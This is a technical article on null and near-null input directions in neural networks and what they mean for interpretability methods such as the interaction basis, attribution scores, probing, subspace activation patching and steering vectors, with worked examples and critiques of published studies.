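For independent standard normal inputs, the smallest eigenvalue of the gradient Gram matrix rises from 0 to about 0.0001, which is 0.00004 times the largest. There is one near-null direction if the threshold is 10⁻⁴ times the largest eigenvalue, and none if it is 10⁻⁵ times. Either count can be correct, depending on how far the input moves. A step of length 1 along (1, −1, 1) changes the output by at most 0.017, which hardly matters for most purposes, but a step of length 100 can change it by 1.7.

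The analyst should therefore choose the threshold based on how large a change in the output they are willing to ignore. Bushnaq and colleagues apply this idea to weights by defining an effective parameter count at an error tolerance ε. If the volume of weight settings with error below ε grows as ε^(k/2), the count is k. Their example is a single weight w whose error is c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. With c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. For tolerances far above 0.0001, the quartic term dominates, the allowed range of w grows as ε^(1/4), and w counts as half a parameter. For tolerances far below 0.0001, the quadratic term dominates and w counts as one parameter.

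The analyst has to choose a tolerance ε, below which squared changes in the output are ignored. When comparing models trained from different random seeds, one option is to use the variance between those models. The same reasoning applies to an input direction. If the root mean square derivative along the direction is s, and the data have standard deviation σ along it, a typical move changes the output by about sσ. The analyst can set the direction aside when sσ is below √ε. Because this estimate is only first-order, it has to be checked by moving inputs along the direction and measuring how much the output changes.

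### Units of measurement

If directions are classified as null by an eigenvalue threshold alone, the result depends on the units of the inputs. Let F(x) = ½(x₁² + x₂²), with both inputs measured in metres and distributed as independent standard normals. The gradient Gram matrix has two eigenvalues of 1. Measuring x₂ in millimetres instead divides its derivative by 1,000, and the eigenvalues become 1 and 0.000001. A threshold of 0.0001 would then classify the second direction as null, although it affects the output as much as the first.

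Changing the inputs' units of measurement cannot create or remove an exact null direction, because it multiplies every gradient by the same invertible matrix. It changes only the number of near-null directions, but in trained networks that is usually the number of interest. Hidden layers have the same ambiguity, since multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but divides the derivative with respect to the neuron's activation by 10.

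### The interaction basis

The interaction basis of Bushnaq and colleagues removes this dependence on units by combining activations and gradients. For a layer with activation vector h, the steps are as follows.

1. Compute the activation Gram matrix A = E[h hᵀ]. The local version of the method subtracts the mean activation first.
2. Rotate to the eigenvectors of A and drop those with eigenvalue zero, along which the data never vary. Divide each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that its average square is 1. This is called whitening.
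3. Compute the gradient Gram matrix in the whitened coordinates and rotate to its eigenvectors. A rotation leaves the average square equal to 1 in every direction, so it does not undo the whitening.
4. Drop the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, which are null directions on the data. Multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that coordinates with more influence on the output are larger.

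Whitening must come first because the gradient is arbitrary in directions where the data do not vary. For example, suppose a layer has three independent, mean-zero activations, the third from a dead unit, and the output is F = 3h₁ + 50h₃. The gradient with respect to h₃ is 50, even though h₃ is always zero on the data and so never affects the output.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on the data | 4 | 1 | 0 |
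| Derivative of F | 3 | 0 | 50 |

The gradient is always (3, 0, 50), so a decomposition of the raw gradients would rank a direction close to the axis of the dead unit, h₃, as the most important. Whitening drops h₃ and replaces h₁ with h₁/2, and the output's derivative with respect to h₁/2 is 6. The gradient step then drops h₂ because its derivative is zero. The only coordinate left is 6 × h₁/2 = 3h₁, which equals the output on all the data.

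If the next layer's weights compensate for an invertible linear change of the activations, the final coordinates stay the same up to sign. This fails when several eigenvalues in the gradient step are equal, because their eigenvectors can then be rotated among themselves. In the example with metres and millimetres, whitening would divide the second input by 1,000 and restore the two equal eigenvalues.

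The original version differentiates the network's final outputs. The local version works backwards from the last layer, each time differentiating the features already found in the next layer. The aim is to make each feature interact with as few features in the next layer as possible. In a network with no nonlinearities, each feature then affects exactly one feature in the next layer, but there is no proof of sparse interactions for nonlinear networks. By default, the published code treats a principal component as zero only if it is below 10⁻¹⁵, so it removes little beyond directions that are zero up to rounding, and near-null directions remain as small coordinates.

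### Which weights are free to change

The interaction basis comes from an approximation to the Hessian, the earlier matrix of second derivatives whose zero eigenvalues mark weight changes that leave the outputs unchanged to first order. Let weight Wᵢⱼ carry activation hⱼ to unit i of the next layer, and let bₖᵢ be the derivative of output k with respect to that unit's pre-activation. The derivative of output k with respect to the weight is bₖᵢhⱼ, so the Hessian entry for two weights in the same layer is, up to a constant,

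E[hⱼhⱼ′ Σₖ bₖᵢbₖᵢ′].

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that the average of this product equals the product of the averages, E[hⱼhⱼ′] × E[Σₖ bₖᵢbₖᵢ′], and that the Hessian entries linking different layers are zero. Each layer's part of the Hessian then has one eigenvalue for every pair of an activation eigenvalue and a gradient eigenvalue. It equals their product, so it is zero if either is zero.

This gives the number of free weight directions. Suppose 1,000 activations feed 50 units through 50,000 weights. If the activations span 900 dimensions and the gradients at the 50 units span 40, there are 900 × 40 = 36,000 non-zero eigenvalues, which leaves 50,000 − 36,000 = 14,000 free directions.

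Treating activations and gradients as independent can hide free weights. Suppose half the inputs produce the activations (1, 0) and the derivatives (1, 0) at the next two units, and the other half produce (0, 1) and (0, 1). Each Gram matrix has two eigenvalues of ½, so the approximation gives all four weights an eigenvalue of ¼. But the weight from the second activation to the first unit carries a signal only on inputs where the first unit has no effect, so small changes to it are harmless. The same holds for the weight from the first activation to the second unit, so the true eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Within a layer, the approximation can't wrongly identify a direction as free, because a direction that is exactly unvarying or null gives a zero eigenvalue in the true Hessian too.

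Ignoring the links between layers hides other ways to change the weights without changing the network's output. In the earlier example F(x) = w₁w₂x, multiplying one weight and dividing the other by the same number leaves F unchanged, but changing only one weight does not. Martens and Grosse tested both assumptions in small networks, and Bushnaq and colleagues still describe them as strong.

A zero eigenvalue also does not guarantee that weights can move larger distances without changing the error. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of an error equal to w₁²w₂². At the origin, the error has zero curvature in both weights. Either weight can move alone without raising the error, but moving both raises it, so the set of zero-error weights is a cross rather than a plane.

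### Synchronised units

The interaction basis also leaves in place a third kind of freedom that Bushnaq and colleagues identify. Suppose two ReLU units are active on exactly the same inputs, with activations h₁ and h₂ and outgoing weights a₁ and a₂. For any positive c, adding c times the first unit's incoming weights and bias to the second's changes the second activation to h₂ + ch₁. Reducing a₁ by ca₂ then compensates:

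(a₁ − ca₂)h₁ + a₂(h₂ + ch₁) = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂.

The outputs on the data stay the same, but the derivative with respect to the first activation changes from a₁ to a₁ − ca₂, so the derivative does not measure a fixed contribution of the first unit. This happens even though both units are live and their activations are not copies of each other.

A block of m synchronised units gives m² free weight directions if its weight rows are linearly independent. Of these, m come from rescaling single units, which any ReLU network allows. A block of 300 units that are always active has 90,000 free directions, compared with 300 directions for 300 units that all switch separately. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect exact synchronisation in real networks, so they propose treating units as synchronised if their activations differ meaningfully on only a few inputs.

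Like the always-active units described earlier, such a block gives null directions if the network has one hidden layer and one output. There are m − 1 of them at the pre-activations. If the next layer has several units, there may be no null directions, and the interaction basis would then keep every dimension of the block.

### Tests on small networks and language models

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the local interaction basis with principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by the variance of the activations and ignores gradients. They used integrated gradients to measure how strongly each feature affected each feature in the next layer, and took the root mean square over the data. They then deleted as many of these interactions as they could, weakest first, without letting performance fall below a set limit.

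Their simplest test used a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and returns the remainder after division by 113. Such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a good feature should contain mainly one frequency. Over five training runs, they examined the first 25 features between the attention and feed-forward layers and found 14 PCA features that seemed to have no effect on later layers, but only 3 in the local basis. PCA also kept many irrelevant features just before the unembedding, though running it after the unembedding, which is a linear map, would have avoided this.

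Removing irrelevant directions did not make the remaining ones clearer. Across the five runs, 74 local basis features and 68 PCA features had more than 90% of their variance in one frequency, counting only the ten most important features in each layer. The local basis had the higher total only because of one run, in which it had 13 such features and PCA had 5. In the other four runs combined, PCA had 63 and the local basis had 61.

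The second small test used networks with two hidden layers of 60 ReLU units, trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. Each image has 3,072 pixel values and the first layer has only 60 units, so at least 3,012 pixel directions are null whatever the weights are. The networks classified only 47% to 48% of test images correctly, compared with 41% for logistic regression on pixels. The local basis needed fewer interactions than PCA at every layer in all five runs, and about 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

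In each layer, the local basis also found one direction that separated animals from vehicles, a distinction that PCA spread over several directions. The direction in the last layer had an area under the ROC curve (the probability that a randomly chosen animal and vehicle are ranked correctly) of 0.932, close to the full network's 0.946. Setting the feature to its average value for the correct group raised accuracy on the ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that the later computation uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles, although some improvement is unsurprising because the intervention gives the network part of the answer.

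The results on language models were much weaker.

| Network | Interactions needed, compared with PCA | Features, compared with PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | fewer across attention in 5 of 5 runs, across the feed-forward layer in 3 of 5 | no consistent advantage in single-frequency features |
| CIFAR-10 | fewer at every layer in 5 of 5 runs | animals and vehicles separated by one direction |
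| Tinystories-1M | fewer across attention and feed-forward layers | no more interpretable |
| GPT-2 Small | slightly fewer in some layers, with noisy results | no more interpretable |

In GPT-2 Small, the researchers could delete 80% to 95% of the interactions in either basis while raising the loss by less than 0.1. They call 0.1 a relatively large increase and chose it only to compare the two bases. A token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four features of the local basis. PCA found similar features, and most of the others had no clear meaning in either basis. One feature responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but the texts that activated it moderately did not fit this description.

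Limited data may explain part of the difference between the two language models. The gradient step used 50,000 sequences for Tinystories-1M, which has 64 entries in its residual stream, but only 500 for GPT-2 Small, which has 768. Processing those 500 sequences took about 24 GPU-hours. Bushnaq and colleagues chose not to run a larger test because even raising the share of removable interactions from 80% to 90% would leave the network too dense to interpret.

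### From activation bases to parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because it can find at most as many features in a layer as the layer has dimensions. If a language model stores thousands of rarely active features in 768 dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Dropping null directions would not help, since the features would still outnumber the remaining directions.

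Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the project, posted a summary online, and one reader suggested another explanation in the comments. A saturated softmax, where one attention weight is almost 1, passes almost no gradient, so the method might miss important connections. Someone replied that gradients evaluated along the whole path from a baseline gave similar results, and that they thought superposition was the more likely explanation. Saturation is still a risk in any search that uses gradients only at the data points.

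Several members of the team later turned from activations to weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and three co-authors, 2025) decomposes a network's weights into a sum of components. The components are trained to be simple, and so that as few as possible are needed to explain the output on any one input. A layer can have more components than dimensions, so the method allows for superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a version that needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. Both papers test their methods on small artificial networks, so they do not show whether the approach would succeed where the interaction basis failed.

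### Whether the weights alone reveal null directions

Finding null directions from the weights would avoid the need to collect gradients. Any direction orthogonal to every row of the first-layer weight matrix W is null, and these directions are exactly the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix WᵀW with eigenvalue zero. This method would find all null directions only if the converse also held, so that every null direction was orthogonal to every row of W.

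The Neural Feature Ansatz, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2024, implies that it does. It states that after training, WᵀW is proportional to a power of the gradient Gram matrix:

WᵀW ∝ Cˢ, for some s > 0.

Raising C to a positive power leaves its zero eigenvalues at zero, so the two matrices would have the same null directions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found support for the ansatz in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, but proved it only for two-layer linear networks, with s = ½.

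Tansley and colleagues extended the proof to linear networks with L layers and showed that the exponent is 1/L. They assume infinitely small training steps and balanced weights, meaning that W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂ and likewise for every later pair of adjacent layers. With two layers,

C = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²,

and each further layer raises the power by one. If training starts from unbalanced weights, weight decay shrinks the imbalance exponentially, and the relation holds in the limit.

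The exponent affects how many directions a threshold removes. Suppose the weight Gram matrix of a five-layer linear network has an eigenvalue a tenth the size of its largest. The corresponding eigenvalue of C is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, times the largest, so a threshold applied to C might remove a direction as near-null when the same threshold applied to the weight Gram matrix would keep it.

Tansley and colleagues checked the result with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional. In a network with five linear layers followed by a ReLU layer, the similarity between W₁ᵀW₁ and the predicted power of the linear part's Gram matrix rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after it. Because the similarity started so high, a value of 0.9 is weak evidence that training has produced the relation.

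The ansatz can fail for nonlinear networks even when training error is zero. In the earlier example F(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), WᵀW is the identity, but C has eigenvalues 3/4 and 1/4, so no positive power of C has equal eigenvalues. Tansley and colleagues add a third unit with weight row (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero. This idle unit doesn't change the function, but it makes WᵀW proportional to C. An idle unit can also hide a null direction. In F(x) = ReLU(x₁), the direction (0, 1) is null, but adding an idle unit with row (0, 1) makes WᵀW the identity, which has no zero eigenvalue.

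Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, prove a relation that does hold in nonlinear networks, provided that training has converged with weight decay. Let h be the input to the weight matrix W, let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to Wh, and let λ be the strength of the decay. When the derivative of the regularised loss with respect to W is zero,

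λW + E[δhᵀ] = 0,

where the average is over the training data. Multiplying by Wᵀ and writing g = Wᵀδ for the loss gradient at h gives

WᵀW = −E[g hᵀ] / λ.

For exactly converged networks, this equation implies that every null direction of the loss on the training data is orthogonal to all the weight rows. If v is orthogonal to g at every training input, multiplying the equation by vᵀ on the left and v on the right gives ‖Wv‖² = 0. Wv is also zero if h · v is zero throughout the data, so weight decay turns a direction along which h does not vary into a null direction. Weight decay also reduces the incoming weights of an idle unit to zero.

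The weights along a near-null direction can be noticeable even though the loss hardly responds to it, because the equation divides by λ. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used λ = 0.0001 in their image classifiers. At that value, if the product of the gradient and the input along a unit vector v averages −0.000001, then ‖Wv‖² is 0.01. The theorem also applies only to the loss gradient, not to logit gradients, and it may not hold for networks whose training stopped before convergence.

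The two sides of this equation were generally more strongly correlated than the two sides of the ansatz in networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also construct training problems in which the ansatz is provably false and its prediction is nearly uncorrelated with the actual weight Gram matrix, while their own equation still holds. The choice between the two relations mattered less for prediction accuracy when they used each to reweight the inputs of a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between data points. Average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets was 85.2% with their equation, 85.1% with the ansatz, and 83.7% without reweighting.

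### Equal gradients from different hidden units

Without weight decay, even networks that compute exactly the same function can have weight Gram matrices with different null spaces. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, study two-layer networks without biases that learn a linear function. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, two units with opposite weight rows can produce a linear function in any direction, and several such pairs can add up to the target. Both of the following networks compute 2x₁:

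- 2 ReLU(x₁) − 2 ReLU(−x₁)
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

The two-unit and four-unit networks both have the gradient (2, 0) wherever it exists, so (0, 1) is a null direction in both. In the two-unit network, the weight rows are orthogonal to (0, 1). In the four-unit network, every unit responds to x₂, but the responses cancel in the output. Its weight Gram matrix is 4 times the identity, so the null direction can't be detected from that matrix.

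Tsikouras and colleagues prove that with two units, every exact fit has both weight rows along the target direction, but with four or more, infinitely many exact fits have weight rows that point in other directions. All of these fits have the same gradient Gram matrix, so an interpreter cannot determine from input gradients which hidden units the network uses. Training without weight decay would not correct a misaligned exact fit, because its error is zero on every input, which makes every weight gradient zero.

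But training usually starts far from such a solution. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed inputs and sufficiently small initial weights that satisfy some conditions on their signs and directions, stochastic gradient descent without weight decay brings every unit close to the target direction or its opposite with high probability. While the network's output is still tiny, the target pulls each unit's weights along the line through these two directions and leaves their perpendicular part almost unchanged, so the aligned part soon dominates. In a run with 1,000 units, every unit stayed within 0.05 radians of the line from step 4,340 until the network had fitted the target, and the error fell below one millionth at step 6,440.

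The aligned solutions also have the smallest possible sum of squared weights. In the example, after rescaling each unit to minimise its squared weights, this sum is 8 for the two-unit network and about 11.3 for the four-unit one. Weight decay would therefore favour the solution where the null direction is visible in the weights. The proof covers only linear targets, so ordinary training may not make null directions visible in the weights of a network that learns a more complicated function.

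## What null directions mean for attribution, probing and steering

Two inputs that differ only along an exact null direction give the same output. If a method gives them different explanations, the difference must come from something other than the network's response to them.

### Attribution scores can change while the output stays the same

In the two-unit network F(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₂ + x₃), moving the input along the null direction v = (1, −1, 1) leaves both hidden activations unchanged. The four inputs below differ only by multiples of v.

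| Input | Hidden activations | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (2, 2) | 4 | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |
| (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) | 4 | (1, 2, 1) | (1.5, 1, 1.5) |
| (2, 0, 2) | (2, 2) | 4 | (1, 2, 1) | (2, 0, 2) |
| (0, 2, 0) | (2, 2) | 4 | (1, 2, 1) | (0, 4, 0) |

Gradient times input ranks x₂ first at (1, 1, 1) and last at (1.5, 0.5, 1.5). It gives x₂ all the credit at (0, 2, 0) and none at (2, 0, 2). A step tv changes the score of feature i by tvᵢgᵢ. These changes add up to t(v · g), which is zero, so the scores always total 4. Checking that the scores add up to the output would not reveal that credit has shifted between features.

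The scores still correctly give the effect of setting a single variable to zero. At (1.5, 0.5, 1.5), setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by 1 and setting x₁ to zero lowers it by 1.5, matching their scores. But the scores do not show that the network relies on x₂ more at the first input than at the second, because everything after the first layer receives the same two numbers at both inputs. Scores for the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃ would avoid the ambiguity, since each sum contributes 2 at all four inputs.

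Attribution patching has the same weakness when an analyst splits its estimate into one term per neuron. Suppose the three inputs are hidden activations and the patch changes them by (0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The terms are 0.5, −1 and 0.5. Each term equals the effect of patching that neuron alone, but patching all three together does not change the output.

### Shifted inputs and the choice of baseline

Kindermans and colleagues propose that an explanation should not change when a constant vector m is added to every input and the first layer compensates for it. A unit with weight row w compensates by subtracting w · m from its bias. If m is orthogonal to every weight row, w · m is always zero and no bias has to change. The reversed ranking above is a case of this test in which the same unmodified network processes both inputs.

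The test network had 1,024 first-layer units for 784 pixels. With generic weights, a layer of this size has a null direction only if more than 240 units are dead, so the shifts tested presumably did need new biases. If the layer had fewer units than pixels, some shifts would need no new biases.

When Kindermans and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, integrated gradients with a black baseline produced the same maps, because the darkest pixel value shifted with the data. With a baseline of zeros, which stayed fixed, the maps changed. Adding a checkerboard image to every input changed the maps for both baselines. For gradient times input, they could choose a shift that produced a map of their choice, such as a hand-drawn cat. SmoothGrad's maps stayed the same whenever those of the method it averaged did.

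In the two-unit network, integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) gives the same scores as gradient times input, so it also reverses the ranking. Shifting the baseline along v by the same amount as the input, to (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), restores the scores (1, 2, 1) for the input (1.5, 0.5, 1.5). Both baselines produce pre-activations of zero and an output of zero, so the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either.

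An analyst could remove the null component from every input before computing the scores. All four inputs in the table then become (0.67, 1.33, 0.67), with scores of (0.67, 2.67, 0.67). However, these scores depend on the units of the inputs, because rescaling an input changes which vectors are perpendicular to the null direction. If x₂ were measured in units a tenth as large, the scores would be (1.96, 0.08, 1.96), and x₂ would go from the highest score to the lowest.

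PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues also tested, passed even with the checkerboard. It divides a unit's activation among the inputs according to how strongly each input varies with that unit across the data, without using the input's own values. For independent standard normal inputs, it would give (1, 2, 1) at all four points in the table. The drawback is that the scores depend on correlations in the data as well as on the network.

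### Probes can read what the output ignores

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. It can use any direction in which the activations vary, including null directions. For example, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is 1 at (1, 1, 1) and 2.5 at (1.5, 0.5, 1.5), so a probe on the input can distinguish the two points even though the network's output is the same at both. With independent standard normal inputs, a probe on the two hidden activations would get no information about this quantity. In a transformer, the skip connections can keep such information readable many layers after a block that does not use it.

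A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers often change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. One version, subspace activation patching, replaces the activation's component along a unit vector v with the corresponding component from another input's activation. The earlier check on candidate null directions uses the same replacement.

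*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a small linear network to show that this test can also mislead. The network maps a number x to the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries x to the output, because h₂ is always zero and the output does not depend on h₁. The h₁ axis is therefore a null direction, even though the data vary along it. The data do not vary along the h₂ axis, but changing h₂ would change the output.

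Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from x = 5. Patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect:

1. The components of (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5) along this vector are 1/√2 and 5/√2, and they differ only because h₁ differs.
2. The patch adds 4/√2 times the vector, which is (2, 2, 0), and gives the hidden vector (3, 2, 1).
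3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The combined patch uses variation in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, to change h₂, which is constant on ordinary inputs. Patching h₁ alone or h₂ alone would do nothing. If the outgoing weight of h₂ were −50 instead of 2, the network would still return x for every x, but the combined patch would give −99. The patch's success therefore depends on a weight that has no effect on the output for ordinary inputs.

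Makelov and colleagues call a direction like h₁ causally disconnected and one like h₂ dormant. A dormant direction has little effect when set to values from other inputs in the data, but can have a large effect at other values. A method that searches for the direction that changes the output most effectively can find one that combines the two.

### The patching illusion in GPT-2 Small

To look for this in a real model, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sentences in which one person gives another an object, and the model has to name the recipient. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the giver's name, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to choose the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these two groups but appeared to contribute little. It has 3,072 hidden units and writes 768 numbers, so at least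 2,304 independent directions in its hidden activations are null.

They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a gradient descent method, to look for a direction that carries the position signal. Each patch came from the same sentence with the names in the opposite order, and a successful patch would make the model name the giver. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the two names. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

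| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching the whole block slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed the null part of the direction, although the null part had no effect on its own. This matches the result from the small network. The direction in the residual stream worked much better, and further checks convinced them that the model does use it.

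The same mechanism may affect fact editing. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple weight change of the kind researchers use to replace a fact a model has learned. Such an edit could activate a dormant direction instead of altering the stored fact. This would explain an earlier finding that edits can succeed in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

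### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along null directions, so most useful directions will have a null part. They see the combined patch as a discovery about distributed representations, not an illusion.

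Wu and colleagues support this with a calculation on the small network. The direction h₃, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, splits into a null part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas patching along h₃ raises it to 5. By this test, h₃ would count as an illusion.

The calculation depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45. Patching along a direction requires a unit vector, and rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would enlarge the gap, but rescaling closes the gap. The rescaled test doesn't support Makelov and colleagues' argument either, because the misleading direction also passes. The network has a single output, so every direction that is not null has a remainder along (0, 2, 1). This small network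 therefore cannot show whether the test works. GPT-2 Small provides better evidence because its block writes 768 numbers, so different directions can have very different remainders.

Makelov and colleagues object that the patch takes activations outside their normal range, but the reply's second and stronger point is that patching h₃ does too. Patching h₃ produces (1, 0, 5), although h₁ and h₃ are equal on every ordinary input. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "faithful" and "misleading" are artificial in the small network, because rotating the hidden coordinates can exchange the two directions. They argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as a feed-forward block and the residual stream. Whether that matters depends on whether one regards those components as meaningful parts of the model.

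Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch flipped at most 4.2% of predictions in a model that gets 91.6% right. In their own study of another language model, DAS directions matched the predicted behaviour about 85% of the time. They conclude that the search found no relevant structure in the block. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components often share a signal. If three components each removed half of the difference, together they would flip the prediction. On either interpretation, the patch is poor evidence that the block stores the order of the names.

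### Steering vectors that differ by a null vector

To steer a language model, researchers add a fixed vector to its activations at some layer while it generates text. They often obtain the vector by taking the average activation on prompts with some trait and subtracting the average on prompts without it. A vector that makes the model more polite, for example, may not represent politeness.

Exact null directions are an obstacle to this inference. In the two-unit network, adding (1, 1, 1) or (−1, 3, −1) raises both pre-activations by 2 at every input. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.17, but they differ by 2v, so they have the same effect at any strength and no experiment on the outputs could show which is the "real" steering vector.

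*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that the same holds for language models. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation h. Steering by adding αv to h changes the logits by approximately αJv. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. If the rank of J is below the dimension of h, there are infinitely many such v₀.

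But a steering vector is the same for every prompt, so v₀ must be null for all of them, and a low rank at every prompt does not guarantee this. The two models in the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, use RMSNorm, which gives a flat direction at each prompt but no fixed null direction. Their vocabularies are also too large for the number of logits to guarantee one.

To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations on 200 prompts and computed their covariance matrix. They found 57 to 63 singular values above 0.01 in Llama, which has 4,096 hidden dimensions, and 116 to 139 in Qwen, which has 2,048. But the covariance matrix contains no derivatives. It identifies directions in which the activations don't vary, and the gradient along those directions can be arbitrarily large. With one activation per prompt, the matrix also has rank at most 199 for any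 model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether these directions match the null space of the Jacobian.

### Do the steering experiments support the argument?

The experiments covered five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered each model with v, and then with v plus a random vector orthogonal to v. Automatic classifiers scored the outputs on 100 test prompts. The average difference was 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible.

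These differences are about as small as the test could detect. If the two sets of 100 scores were independent samples from the same distribution, chance would produce an average absolute difference of about 0.11. The classifier results therefore provide little evidence that the random vectors matter.

A random vector can also have little effect on a trait score without lying in a null space. Suppose the score depends on a single direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A random vector typically has a component along that direction of only 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of its length. Adding it would barely change the score, even if every direction in the space strongly affected something else. A vector can be orthogonal to v and still lie outside the null space of J.

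In a separate, more direct test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added an orthogonal vector as long as v and measured the distance between the logits before and after. They also replaced v with a random vector of the same length. The table shows four of their ten cases.

| Model and trait | Effect of adding v | Effect of adding the orthogonal vector to v | Effect of replacing v with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
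| Qwen, formality | 43.73 | 40.93 | 57.78 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.06 | 118.24 | 165.91 |
| Llama, formality | 119.12 | 64.36 | 136.58 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.88 | 98.70 | 144.28 |

A null vector would give zero in the third column, but across the ten cases the orthogonal vector moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as v did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the third column is always smaller than the fourth. That would happen even without a null space, because replacing v both removes v and adds something new. If the two effects are perpendicular, the fourth column should equal the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two. In nine of the ten cases, this prediction is within about 7% of the measured value.

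The distances do not show how much the predictions changed, because they include any shift common to all the logits, which does not affect the softmax output. Llama-3.1 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so adding 0.18 to every logit would produce a distance of about 64 without changing any probability. Distances between log-probabilities would exclude such shifts.

Another experiment compared v with the direction of greatest variance in the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the classifier scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath see this as their most striking evidence that different vectors can be equivalent. But if the score responds linearly and the vectors have equal length, their effects can match only if the part of the second vector perpendicular to v counteracts its negative component along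 v. That perpendicular direction would need about 1.8 times the effect of v per unit length, so it could not be null. The scores could also be similar because neither vector changed the sentiment score much.

Some other results are above the threshold. Over 50 random directions at strength 1, the average difference was 0.24 for politeness and 0.27 for sentiment in Llama, and 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen. In a test with different kinds of prompts, truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on prompts like those used to extract the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers. But the measure divides by the standard deviation, so noise in the scores should normally make a real difference look smaller.

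It is also unclear whether the linear approximation holds at the strengths they used. The trait scores for v and for v plus an orthogonal vector stayed close up to a strength of 3, which Venkatesh and Kurapath take as evidence that the nonlinear part is negligible. But the scores could stay close even if both changed nonlinearly with strength. A direct test would check whether doubling the strength doubles the change in the logits. The near-perpendicular effects in the table are weak evidence for approximate linearity at the strength used there, but they aren't evidence for it at larger strengths.

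Steering success is still poor evidence that a vector represents a concept, because many vectors can produce the same trait score. The experiments do not show that a large null space causes this. To test that, one would take the extra vector from the smallest singular directions of Jacobians stacked over many prompts, add it at full steering strength, and compare the log-probabilities on new prompts.

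### The Jacobian lens and what averaging hides

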